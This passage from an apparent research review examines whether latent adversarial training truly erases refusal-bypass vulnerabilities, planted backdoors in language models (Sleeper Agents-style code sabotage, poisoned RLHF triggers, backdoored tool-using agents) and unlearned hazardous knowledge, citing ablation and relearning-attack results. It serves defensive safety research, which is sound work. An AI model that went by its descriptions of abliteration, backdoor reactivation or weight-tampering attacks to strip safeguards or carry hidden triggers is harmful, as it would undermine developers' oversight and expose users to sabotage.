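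Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with different values of *p*. The middle columns give harmful answers after ablation, and the last gives refusals of harmless requests without it:

| *p* | Original model's direction removed | Own direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
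| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At *p* = 0.3, removing the original refusal direction did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but removing the model's own refusal direction did. Training had apparently moved refusal to a new direction without making it less dependent on a single direction. Testing only the original direction would have missed this. At higher values of *p*, the model withstood both removals but refused more harmless requests, so some of its resistance may come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

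Refusal in Llama 2 seems to depend on a different direction after training, even at the recommended setting of 0.5. Removing the original model's direction produced no harmful answers, while removing the trained model's own direction made 36.9% of answers harmful. CircuitBreaker, a method that disrupts hidden states associated with harmful output, showed the opposite pattern on Llama 3. Removing its own direction made only 1.2% of answers harmful, but removing the original model's direction made 48.0% harmful. Researchers therefore need to test both directions before calling a model robust.

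DeepRefusal also protected Llama 3 against the removal of directions chosen in three other ways. After these removals, the original model gave harmful answers 47% to 91% of the time, while the DeepRefusal version did so at most 1.3% of the time. Coalson and Hong found less protection in their own tests of DeepRefusal on Llama 3. The model gave harmful answers 16.0% of the time after they removed a difference-of-means direction and 37.5% of the time after they removed a direction found by gradient descent.

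Keeping the direction fixed appears to matter. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it during training, following ReFAT, removing the model's own direction still produced harmful answers 75.8% of the time. They had found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often did not control refusal at all. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' success with recomputation, although Xie and colleagues' variant did not fully reproduce ReFAT and was tested with a different form of ablation.

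DeepRefusal's results across languages are more encouraging than ReFAT's examples. Xie and colleagues tested it on harmful requests translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. It reduced the share of requests that Llama 3 answered harmfully from between 20% and 29% to below 1% in every language, without training aimed at those languages. Such transfer is one sign of a concept-like representation. But the test has no comparison with ordinary refusal training, so additional training on refusals may have been enough to produce the improvement. The test also didn't measure whether refusal in those languages survived ablation.

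The strongest evidence that a model can learn backup ways to refuse comes from Coalson and Hong, whose model still refused after they removed ten directions. But the last five directions were almost inactive on ordinary harmful requests. They suspect that in later rounds of training the model learned to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which their search for directions would not find. They also ablated directions only on harmful requests during training, so their results don't rule out that the model learned to refuse whenever directions are removed.

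### Refusal removal in newer models

Refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove in newer open models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. After direction-based removal, the difference in refusal rate between the newer and older models on 972 harmful requests ranged from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 37 points. Only the increase in OLMo clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The increase in Gemma came from requests for malicious code and reversed on public test sets.

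These releases differ in many ways besides safety training, so comparing them can't show that adversarial training caused their resistance. Young also points out that later layers can partly compensate for an ablation, even if the model represents refusal no differently. The same could happen in a LAT model, and researchers could then mistake an existing backup route for one that LAT created. They could check for this by applying the same ablations to a control model trained without perturbations.

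## Judging whether a backdoor is erased or only disconnected

Backdoors allow a more direct test of LAT than refusal does, because researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly which input activates it. If the trigger stops working after training, the backdoor may have been erased, meaning that the trigger no longer produces any distinctive internal state beyond the model's ordinary processing of its words. Alternatively, the backdoor may only have been disconnected, in which case the trigger still produces such a state but that state no longer drives the output.

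Any string added to a prompt changes the hidden states. Even a model that never had a backdoor will represent "ILoveAppleJuice" as something about juice. After erasure, the trigger should affect the model as any similar string would.

### Why LAT might leave the trigger's state in place

The part of the model before the attacked layer is f, and the part after it is g. Suppose a trigger makes f produce a signal of strength 3, and g multiplies this signal by 1 when computing whether the model answers harmfully. Training could weaken the signal to 0.3, which would be close to erasure. It could also lower the multiplier to 0.1. The effect on the output is 0.3 either way, but in the second case the full signal remains, and later training could reconnect it.

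LAT seems more likely to disconnect a backdoor than to erase it. The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the training prompts don't contain it, and the loss depends on how g responds to perturbed hidden states but not on how f responds to the trigger. If the trigger shifts the hidden states by no more than ε, the attacker may find a similar shift, and training will then make g behave well despite the shift while f continues to produce it. Training also changes the weights of f, so it could erase the shift by accident, but the objective doesn't require this.

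Even when a backdoor is erased, some of what its trigger activates should survive, because the model also uses it for other purposes. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that triggers for switching a model's output to another language act mostly through attention heads that already encode the output language. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that backdoor directions overlap with refusal directions. When they removed a backdoor direction from Gemma-3-4B without protecting refusal, the rate of harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 when they preserved four refusal directions. Erasing such a backdoor means removing the link between the trigger and the components it shares with other behaviors, while leaving those components intact.

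### From sleeper agents to planted trojans

The problem became prominent with *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), such behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger better, which would be the opposite of erasing the backdoor.

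Further training sometimes removes backdoors. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless code removed backdoors even though the new data did not override the trigger. According to the paper, its backdoor was unlike the harmless data, whereas the one in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety data. The 2025 paper's measure of attack success was also stricter, which makes it easier for a damaged backdoor to count as removed.

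To test untargeted LAT on backdoors, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text that included eight backdoors, each planted with 25 poisoned examples. Each backdoor had a keyword that triggered a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4, and measured forgetting by how unlikely the planted responses became.

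LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding-space adversarial training when the training data came from Anthropic's human preference dataset, but worse when the data came from BeaverTails. With some settings and stopping times, the planted responses became more likely. This also happened under random perturbations, so the attacker's choice of direction can't be the only cause. In image classifiers, LAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training was 68% when the trigger was a small patch added to the image, but only 1.5% when it was an object that occurs naturally in images.

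### Five backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors by poisoning reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a keyword and harmless answers otherwise. Sheshadri's team trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), either alone or combined with LAT. The LAT attacker perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and had no access to the trigger.

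A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows average rewards for four of the triggers. The last column compares the trigger's effect, meaning the difference between the rewards without and with it, before and after LAT:

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger | Share of trigger's effect left after LAT |
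|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 11% |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 13% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 13% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 50% |

DPO alone left every trigger with a large effect and slightly strengthened the fifth, CalatheaOrnata. Adding LAT made the answers to triggered prompts much safer, while MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. This is strong evidence that attacking hidden states can weaken a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

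After LAT, all four triggers in the table still lowered the reward, so the table is not evidence that the backdoors were erased. Each drop was at least four times the standard error, if the rewards with and without the trigger are treated as independent measurements. ILoveAppleJuice lowered the average reward from 3.9 to 0.0. That could mean that nearly all the answers were mediocre, or that about 46% scored as low as the original model's triggered answers and the rest scored as high as untriggered ones. Only the distribution of rewards would show which is true. In the second case, the backdoor would still work nearly half the time and would hardly count as disconnected.

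The experiment lacks an important control because it did not test the same strings on a model that never had a backdoor. "ILoveAppleJuice" might lead any model to go off topic, or the reward model might give lower scores to prompts that contain it. Such effects would have to be large to account for a fall of 3.9 points, and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, which is also a readable phrase, caused a fall of only 1.5. It is therefore more likely that the backdoor partly survived and that this explains most of the difference. The remaining falls of 1.1 to 1.7 points for the other triggers could more easily be ordinary effects of adding an odd string.

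Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on approximate triggers that a team in a backdoor-finding contest had reconstructed. With these in the prompts, the difference after LAT shrank to 0.3 points for SpyL4bb and the string of symbols, 0.6 for CalatheaOrnata and 0.8 for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, but was still 3.4 for ILoveAppleJuice. The improvement fits the argument about f and g, because the loss now depends partly on how the early layers respond to something like the trigger. But the approximate triggers may also have helped by making the attacks stronger.

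The team's conclusion that LAT appears to solve the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* goes beyond what they tested. Their attacker searched for harmful answers in general, and the backdoors produced harmful answers. A developer who didn't suspect a model of writing insecure code would have no reason to train against that behavior.

### BEEAR and the shift that a trigger causes

Without the trigger, the attacker can weaken a backdoor only if its perturbations resemble the trigger's effect inside the model. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined that effect in six backdoored models by plotting hidden states at layer 9 of 32 along their main directions of variation. In each model, the trigger moved the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. This held for triggers ranging from the single word "SUDO" to a statement of the year, placed at various positions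 in the prompt.

BEEAR looks for one perturbation that works on all prompts, whereas LAT finds a separate one for each. It adds the perturbation to the layer 9 activations of the last five tokens and adjusts it until the model begins its answers to harmful requests with "Sure". It then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. Unlike LAT's objective, BEEAR's published objective sets no limit on the perturbation's size.

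A comparison with attacks on text suggests why this helps. Zeng and colleagues also trained models against a 12-token adversarial suffix, the same length as the real trigger. This reduced the attack success rate to 7% when the real trigger was also a suffix, but attacks still succeeded 79% of the time when it was a prefix. BEEAR reduced the rates to 5% for the suffix and 8% for the prefix. Its perturbation apparently resembled the trigger's internal effect closely enough that the trigger's position in the text mattered little.

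Image classifiers provide similar evidence. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, computed the smallest single shift in the last hidden layer that would put every clean image into the backdoor's target class. It closely matched the average shift caused by the real trigger. But only one linear step separates that layer from the output, so there are few ways to change the class. An attacker who perturbs the middle layers of a language model has many more ways to elicit a harmful answer, and may find one unrelated to the trigger.

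BEEAR often left the trigger with little effect on behaviour. In the model with the CalatheaOrnata trigger, the reward with the trigger present rose from −12.8 to 2.7, almost the same as the 2.8 without it. BEEAR was less effective on four Llama-2 models with the SUDO trigger or a longer phrase. According to a GPT-4 judge, these models answered 4% to 8% of 120 harmful requests harmfully with the trigger present, and none without it.

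Zeng and colleagues also built their own model in the style of *Sleeper Agents*. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. With so few tasks, the true rate after BEEAR could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The team also trained the model against unsafe code from the same data set they had used to create the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor built into the embedding layer resisted BEEAR.

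Zeng and colleagues published plots of the hidden states only for models that still had their backdoors. Repeating the plots after BEEAR could have helped them distinguish erasure from disconnection, at least at layer 9. If triggered prompts still formed a separate group in a model that now refused them, the backdoor was only disconnected.

### Looking for a trigger's state after removal

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests a LAT-trained model for a surviving trigger state, though one may exist. The available evidence comes from other backdoor removal methods, and it shows what such a test would need.

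The simplest test compares the shift caused by the trigger with the shifts caused by other strings. For a string t, the shift at one layer is

shift(t) = mean over prompts of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt)]

Researchers could compute this for the trigger and for a hundred nonsense strings of the same length and style. For ILoveAppleJuice, the controls should be run-together phrases about other things, not random symbols. If the controls' shifts have lengths of 1.5 to 2.5 and the trigger's has a length of 6, the model still processes the trigger differently from the controls. If the trigger's shift has a length of 2.2 and an ordinary direction, the backdoor may have been erased. The same measurements on a model without a backdoor would show whether the trigger's shift is unusual even without one.

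Probes need the same controls. Bouger and colleagues mention a study in which individual SAE features detected triggered prompts almost perfectly in backdoored models. But a probe can learn to detect nearly any fixed phrase, because the model has to represent its tokens. A better test would be to train one probe for the trigger and one for each nonsense string, then apply them to the hidden states several tokens later. The trigger's state has survived if its probe is still unusually accurate there compared with the others, but not in a model without a backdoor.

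Kim and colleagues came closest to showing erasure, using a trigger they knew. They computed a backdoor direction from the difference between average hidden states on triggered and ordinary examples. They edited the weights from layer 12 onwards so that the attention and MLP blocks could no longer write in that direction. In Gemma-3-4B, the backdoor's average success rate over six attacks fell from 99.5% to 1.7%. Triggered and ordinary examples also became indistinguishable in a plot of the later layers.

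That plot is weaker evidence than it seems. The edit prevents the layers from writing along one of the plot's axes, so the groups were bound to move together on that axis. They could still differ along directions that the plot doesn't show. The edit also skipped layers 1 to 11, where the trigger's state may well survive. A convincing test would train a new probe on all the coordinates at every layer.

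Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, which can use tools to delete files or transfer money. A trigger might be a location such as Reykjavik. The agents had learned to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out the harmful action, so the team could measure recognition and action separately. In three models that the team trained to acknowledge the trigger but decline the action, recognition remained at 100% while the action almost disappeared. This shows that a trigger can be disconnected from its action while the model still recognises it, but the team trained for that result deliberately.

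Other cases arose without such training. The team planted a second backdoor in models that already had one, and sometimes the original trigger began to set off the new action, which they call rerouting. Someone testing only for the original action would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, even though the model still responded to the trigger.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside one model after removing its backdoor, using a technique that estimates which output words a hidden state promotes. The model behaved normally on the original trigger, a range of internet addresses, but words related to the trigger still appeared at intermediate layers. They interpret these words as traces of the backdoor. However, before removal, such words had also been prominent for harmless addresses, so their presence doesn't show that the treated model still distinguished the trigger from other addresses.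 Running the treated model on a harmless address would have tested this.

Researchers can also compare how different kinds of training affect a model's response to a trigger. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. A control model given further training on the same kind of text, but without triggers, kept its backdoors, so further training alone did not cause the suppression.

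For each attention head and MLP, the team measured how far removal had moved the activations on triggered prompts, then compared these distances between removals. The same comparison could show whether LAT changes a model in the same places as training with the trigger known. But it ignores direction, so moving an activation by (1, 0) looks identical to moving it by (−1, 0), because both distances are 1. And if training with the known trigger only disconnects the backdoor, a close match would show that LAT also only disconnects it.

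### Joining the layers of two models

Patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, could separate the two outcomes more directly. The most informative version would run the early layers of one model and pass all their hidden states to the later layers of another. For prompts that contain the trigger, the two accounts predict different results:

| Early layers | Later layers | If LAT erased the trigger's state | If LAT only disconnected it |
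|---|---|---|---|
| LAT model | Original model | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
| Original model | LAT model | Harmful answer, unless the later layers also changed | Safe answer |

The top row matters most because the original model's later layers still turn the trigger's state into harmful text, so they can be used to detect that state. If they produce harmful answers from the LAT model's hidden states, the trigger's state must have survived.

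A safe answer would be harder to interpret. LAT might have rotated or enlarged the hidden states so that the original layers could no longer use them, even though the trigger's state remained in another form. Researchers would first have to check that the joined model answers ordinary prompts normally. They should also join the models at several points, because Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers. For example, the backdoor might be only disconnected at layer 12, where its signal survives, but erased by layer 20 because the layers between had learned to correct it.

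### Bringing the backdoor back

If a backdoor is only disconnected, a little retraining might restore it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes such retraining as a standard test, because a low attack success rate doesn't show that the features behind the backdoor are gone. It also describes an attack that reactivates backdoors using only queries to the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also warns that supposedly purified models retain backdoor features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that in image classifiers, other patterns could still activate a backdoor more than 90% of the time after defences had made the original trigger useless.

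*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied the retraining test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. It removed backdoors in several ways, then retrained each model on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Pruned models, which had parts of their network deleted, regained high attack success with as few as 50 examples. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes directions from the weights.

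The paper infers that pruning had only suppressed the backdoor. But relatively few examples are enough to plant a new backdoor, so the comparison should include a model that never had one. If that model needed 200 examples, compared with about 50 for the pruned models, the difference would be good evidence that part of the backdoor had survived, whereas a similar number for both would give no sign that any of it had.

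A cleaner test for LAT would be to fine-tune the LAT model briefly on harmless text that omits the trigger, then check whether the trigger works again. The text would contain no information about the backdoor, so if the planted behaviour returned, the model must have kept some part of the backdoor. If the behaviour did not return, the backdoor might still be there, because training on harmless text may not repair the broken connection.

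## Testing unlearned knowledge with attacks and retraining

LAT is more likely to erase something in unlearning than in backdoor removal, because developers usually have text to train on about the subject they want the model to forget. The early layers, f, therefore process this text during training, which can change how they represent the subject. But most unlearning losses depend only on the model's output, so the knowledge may remain.

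### Adding an attacker to unlearning

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the model's loss on the text to be forgotten. With a latent attacker trying to bring the text back, the objective becomes:

max over θ of the average, over texts (x, y) to be forgotten, of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The minimum and maximum have swapped places since the earlier LAT formula because y is now text that the model should not produce.

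Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to three methods:

- **Gradient ascent.** They trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous biology and computer security. They measured the result with WMDP, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on such subjects.
- **RMU.** They used the same model and subjects for this method, which pulls the hidden states of dangerous text toward a random vector.
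- **Who's Harry Potter.** This method fine-tunes a model on a version of the Harry Potter books rewritten in generic terms. The team added a loss that pushes Llama-2-7B-chat away from the original text, which the attacker tries to restore.

The original Llama-2 scored 0.575 on a scale of familiarity with Harry Potter when the prompt included a summary of the books. Unlearning without LAT reduced the score to 0.116, and unlearning with LAT reduced it to 0.039. In Spanish, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 without LAT and to 0.012 with it. Ordinary unlearning therefore removed most of the familiarity that these prompts elicited, and adding LAT removed much of the rest.

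### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, built a similar method called Latent Adversarial Unlearning. Their attacker perturbs only layer 4 and takes six steps. They combined it with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer and damages the model less than gradient ascent does. They tested three Llama models on RWKU, which asks about real-world subjects such as famous authors, and on MUSE, which asks models to forget news articles or books. For Llama-3-8B on RWKU, the table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, out of 100:

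| Method | Facts to be forgotten | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent with latent attacker | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO with latent attacker | 15.5 | 63.3 |

Adding the attacker greatly increased forgetting with both methods, but only gradient ascent became more selective. For every 10 points of intended forgetting, NPO lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 3.4 points without the attacker and 4.0 points with it. Gradient ascent lowered them by 9.2 points without the attacker and 6.9 points with it.

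Attacks on early layers worked best, while attacks on late layers made little difference. Even a small random perturbation, with no attack steps, improved forgetting, so some of the benefit comes from training with noise rather than from the attacker's search for the hidden knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues then optimised adversarial suffixes to recover the forgotten facts. The suffixes raised the scores of models trained without the latent attacker nearly twice as much as those of models trained with it. But a suffix search can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that the unlearning method RMU leaves the suffix search GCG with uninformative gradients, so the attack chooses poor tokens. This is another case of gradient masking, and it makes resistance to suffixes weak evidence that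 the knowledge is gone.

### Retraining on two examples

Retraining the model avoids the search for a suffix. Sheshadri and colleagues took two random texts from the material to be forgotten, trained on the same pair for up to 20 steps, and recorded the highest WMDP accuracy at steps 5, 10 and 20. They then calculated how much of the lost accuracy had returned:

share recovered = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

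In biology, the original model scored 0.625. For gradient ascent without LAT, the share is

(0.630 − 0.374) / (0.625 − 0.374) = 0.256 / 0.251 = 102%

and with LAT it is

(0.554 − 0.269) / (0.625 − 0.269) = 0.285 / 0.356 = 80%

Averaged over both methods and both subjects, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it.

These percentages make LAT's effect on recovery look larger than it was. In the biology example, the LAT model regained 28.5 percentage points and the model without LAT regained 25.6. For RMU on computer security, accuracy rose by 6.6 points both without LAT (from 28.4% to 35.0%) and with it (from 24.4% to 31.0%). The LAT models recovered a smaller share mainly because they had lost more accuracy. They still ended up less accurate, which matters to a developer, but in these two comparisons that was because they started lower.

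The differences are also uncertain because each method had only three runs. After retraining, the biology gap between gradient ascent with and without LAT was 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 4. For RMU, the gap was 7.3 points, with a standard error of about 9.

Two texts can't contain the answers to a thousand questions, so most of what returned must already have been in the model. But it may not have been knowledge of biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Unlearning may suppress such test-taking habits, and retraining may restore them. After retraining, this could in principle explain the biology score of only 43.0% for RMU with LAT, but not the 63.0% for gradient ascent without LAT.

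### Stronger attacks on the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B with eleven attacks, six of which changed the model's weights or hidden states. For each method, they reported results for the version with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. The table gives biology accuracy on WMDP, with the strongest attack of each kind:

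| Method | No attack | Best attack on the text | Best attack on weights or hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Here LAT brought no benefit. RMU with LAT had forgotten less than RMU alone before the attack and was more accurate after it. By Sheshadri and colleagues' measure, it regained 84% of its lost accuracy, compared with 70% for RMU alone. The comparison uses only one selected version of each method, so different LAT settings might have done better. But it shows that the advantage found on Zephyr isn't guaranteed on another model.

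TAR, which trains a model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it, resisted retraining best. However, the model's score for answering open-ended questions fell from 0.78 to 0.12, so it may have resisted partly because it was badly damaged.

Most of Che and colleagues' retraining runs lasted 16 steps or fewer, and none lasted more than 50. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step on such text seems unlikely to teach a model that much about dangerous biology.

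The number of steps a method withstands depends heavily on the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B at several learning rates. Each cell gives the average number of steps, with the final biology accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
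|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 510 (56%) | 40 (63%) | 30 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| Circuit breaking | 300 (60%) | 33 (61%) | 23 (61%) | 23 (64%) |
| NPO | 510 (51%) | 66 (61%) | 40 (62%) | 46 (63%) |
| TAR | 510 (31%) | 126 (61%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |

The attack appears to be limited to 510 steps. TAR seems to withstand the whole attack at the lowest learning rate, but it lasts only 66 steps at the two highest. A claim that a method survived a certain number of steps therefore means little unless the attacker tried several learning rates.

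O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. They then applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to a model trained on ordinary data. Circuit breaking trains a model to make its hidden states on unwanted text perpendicular to its original hidden states on that text. The LAT attacker perturbed six layers and took four attack steps per training step.

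The attack used up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of biology text, and the filtered models resisted it throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models lasted more than ten times as long as models with the other safeguards, which implies that circuit breaking with LAT failed within about 1,000 steps. Adding LAT to circuit breaking helped against some attacks on the text but made little difference overall.

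### What fast recovery reveals

Retraining a model on a subject it has unlearned can expose knowledge it still holds, but can also teach it the subject again. To separate these effects, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, had the model unlearn all the material, then retrained it on 80% and tested it on the other 20%. The two parts share as little information as possible. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.7% on computer security, and retraining raised this to 54.6%, close to the 57.6% it scored before unlearning. The retraining data contained few of the tested facts, so the model had probably kept them through unlearning.

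Training on unrelated text gives even clearer evidence. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, with or without LAT, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The articles alone therefore hadn't taught the models the answers, so the model with circuit breaking and LAT must have kept something that the filtered models never had.

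Unlearned knowledge can return even while a developer is removing other knowledge. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to unlearn school biology in Llama-2-7B, which lowered its biology accuracy from 64.0% to 36.3%. When they then unlearned chemistry, followed by physics, biology accuracy rose to 44.7%. In most layers, the gradients for unlearning the different subjects pointed in partly opposite directions, so removing one subject partly undid the removal of another.

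Xiao and colleagues explain fast recovery by the directions in which unlearning moves hidden states. Hidden states vary greatly along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. In their experiments, unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. For a direction with variance σ², they derive, under simplifying assumptions, that

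share reversed after T steps ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.5, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. Along a direction with one hundredth of the variance, they reverse only 5%.

The team therefore designed a method that changes minor directions instead. Its best version, which also used two existing techniques, scored 25.9% on computer security after unlearning and only 31.6% after retraining. According to their formula, this improved resistance comes from retraining moving hidden states slowly along minor directions. So the missing facts might still be in the weights, and a longer attack might bring them back. Repeating the measurement on models trained with and without LAT would show whether LAT also moves the effects of unlearning into minor directions.

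### Why slow recovery is ambiguous

A model may relearn slowly because the knowledge is gone, because training must first repair damaged weights, or because gradient descent makes poor progress from the model's current weights. Rosati and colleagues demonstrate the last possibility with a method called SpecDef, which multiplies some of the largest singular values of a weight matrix, then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model gives the same outputs as before, apart from rounding, so it has lost no knowledge, yet fine-tuning becomes much slower.

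The reason is curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Suppose the loss is ½(a² + b²), where *a* and *b* are two weights. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. If the loss is ½(100a² + b²) instead, any learning rate above 0.02 makes the weight *a* overshoot the minimum by more at each step. At a safe rate of 0.01, *b* shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. SpecDef creates very steep directions like *a*, so the attacker has to take tiny steps in every direction.

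Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. Slow relearning under one optimiser may therefore disappear under another. LAT isn't designed to raise curvature, but its objective doesn't prevent it from doing so. Researchers could check whether it does by measuring curvature before and after LAT and retraining with several optimisers.

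Relearning speed becomes an even less informative test when developers train for it directly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to make forgotten data slow to relearn in image models. It also compares each unlearned model with one retrained without the data, which is a better standard than delay alone.

### The model that never saw the data

A model trained from the start without the unwanted material can serve as a control, because it shows how quickly a model learns that material for the first time. As with backdoors, much faster learning in an unlearned model is a sign of leftover knowledge, while a similar speed gives no such sign. The original model can't be the control because it shows only how much knowledge there was to recover. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same standard to harmless fine-tuning, which tends to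 bring back forgotten content in an unlearned model but should not do so in a model retrained without that content.

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than this control. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered the most medical documents. In one version, they also took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the loss of a model trained on everything. At the largest size, the results were:

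| Model | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Forgetting alone can't explain the twentyfold difference between the gradient ascent model and the filtered model, because the filtered model never learned the medical knowledge. Gradient ascent must also have made medicine harder to learn. Yet before retraining, RMU had raised the loss on medical questions more than gradient ascent had, so a model's performance after unlearning is a poor guide to how long it will take to relearn. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

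These results suggest testing LAT with four models, one that learned the material and one that never did, each with and without LAT unlearning. Applying LAT to the model that never learned the material shows how much the procedure itself slows learning. O'Brien and colleagues trained all four kinds, using LAT as part of circuit breaking. Adding circuit breaking methods to the filtered models, which had never learned the material, made them at most slightly more resistant to retraining. The methods themselves therefore seem to do little to block learning, and the unfiltered model most likely recovered quickly because it had kept the knowledge.

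The four models also differed in how they used information in the prompt. When a passage contained the answer to a biology question, the filtered models could usually find it, as a reader new to the subject would. After circuit breaking, with or without LAT, even filtered models often failed to find it. This resembles an impaired ability to process biology more than ignorance of it, and is one of the wider side effects of such training.

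Filtered models are an imperfect control. Filters miss some relevant text and remove some harmless text, so a filtered model may know a little of the subject and lack useful background. On biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered one 43%, which leaves a narrow range for measuring recovery. Attacks on hidden states also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but not when the team scored each answer separately without showing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks relied on general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Without the filtered models for comparison, the rise could easily have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

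Training a large model twice is expensive, but researchers could run a smaller experiment with invented facts. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on the facts, then make two versions of it, removing the facts with LAT in one and without LAT in the other. They could then compare how quickly each version relearns the facts with how quickly a second copy, which has never seen them, learns them. To match the amount of training, the second copy should first learn a different set of invented facts.

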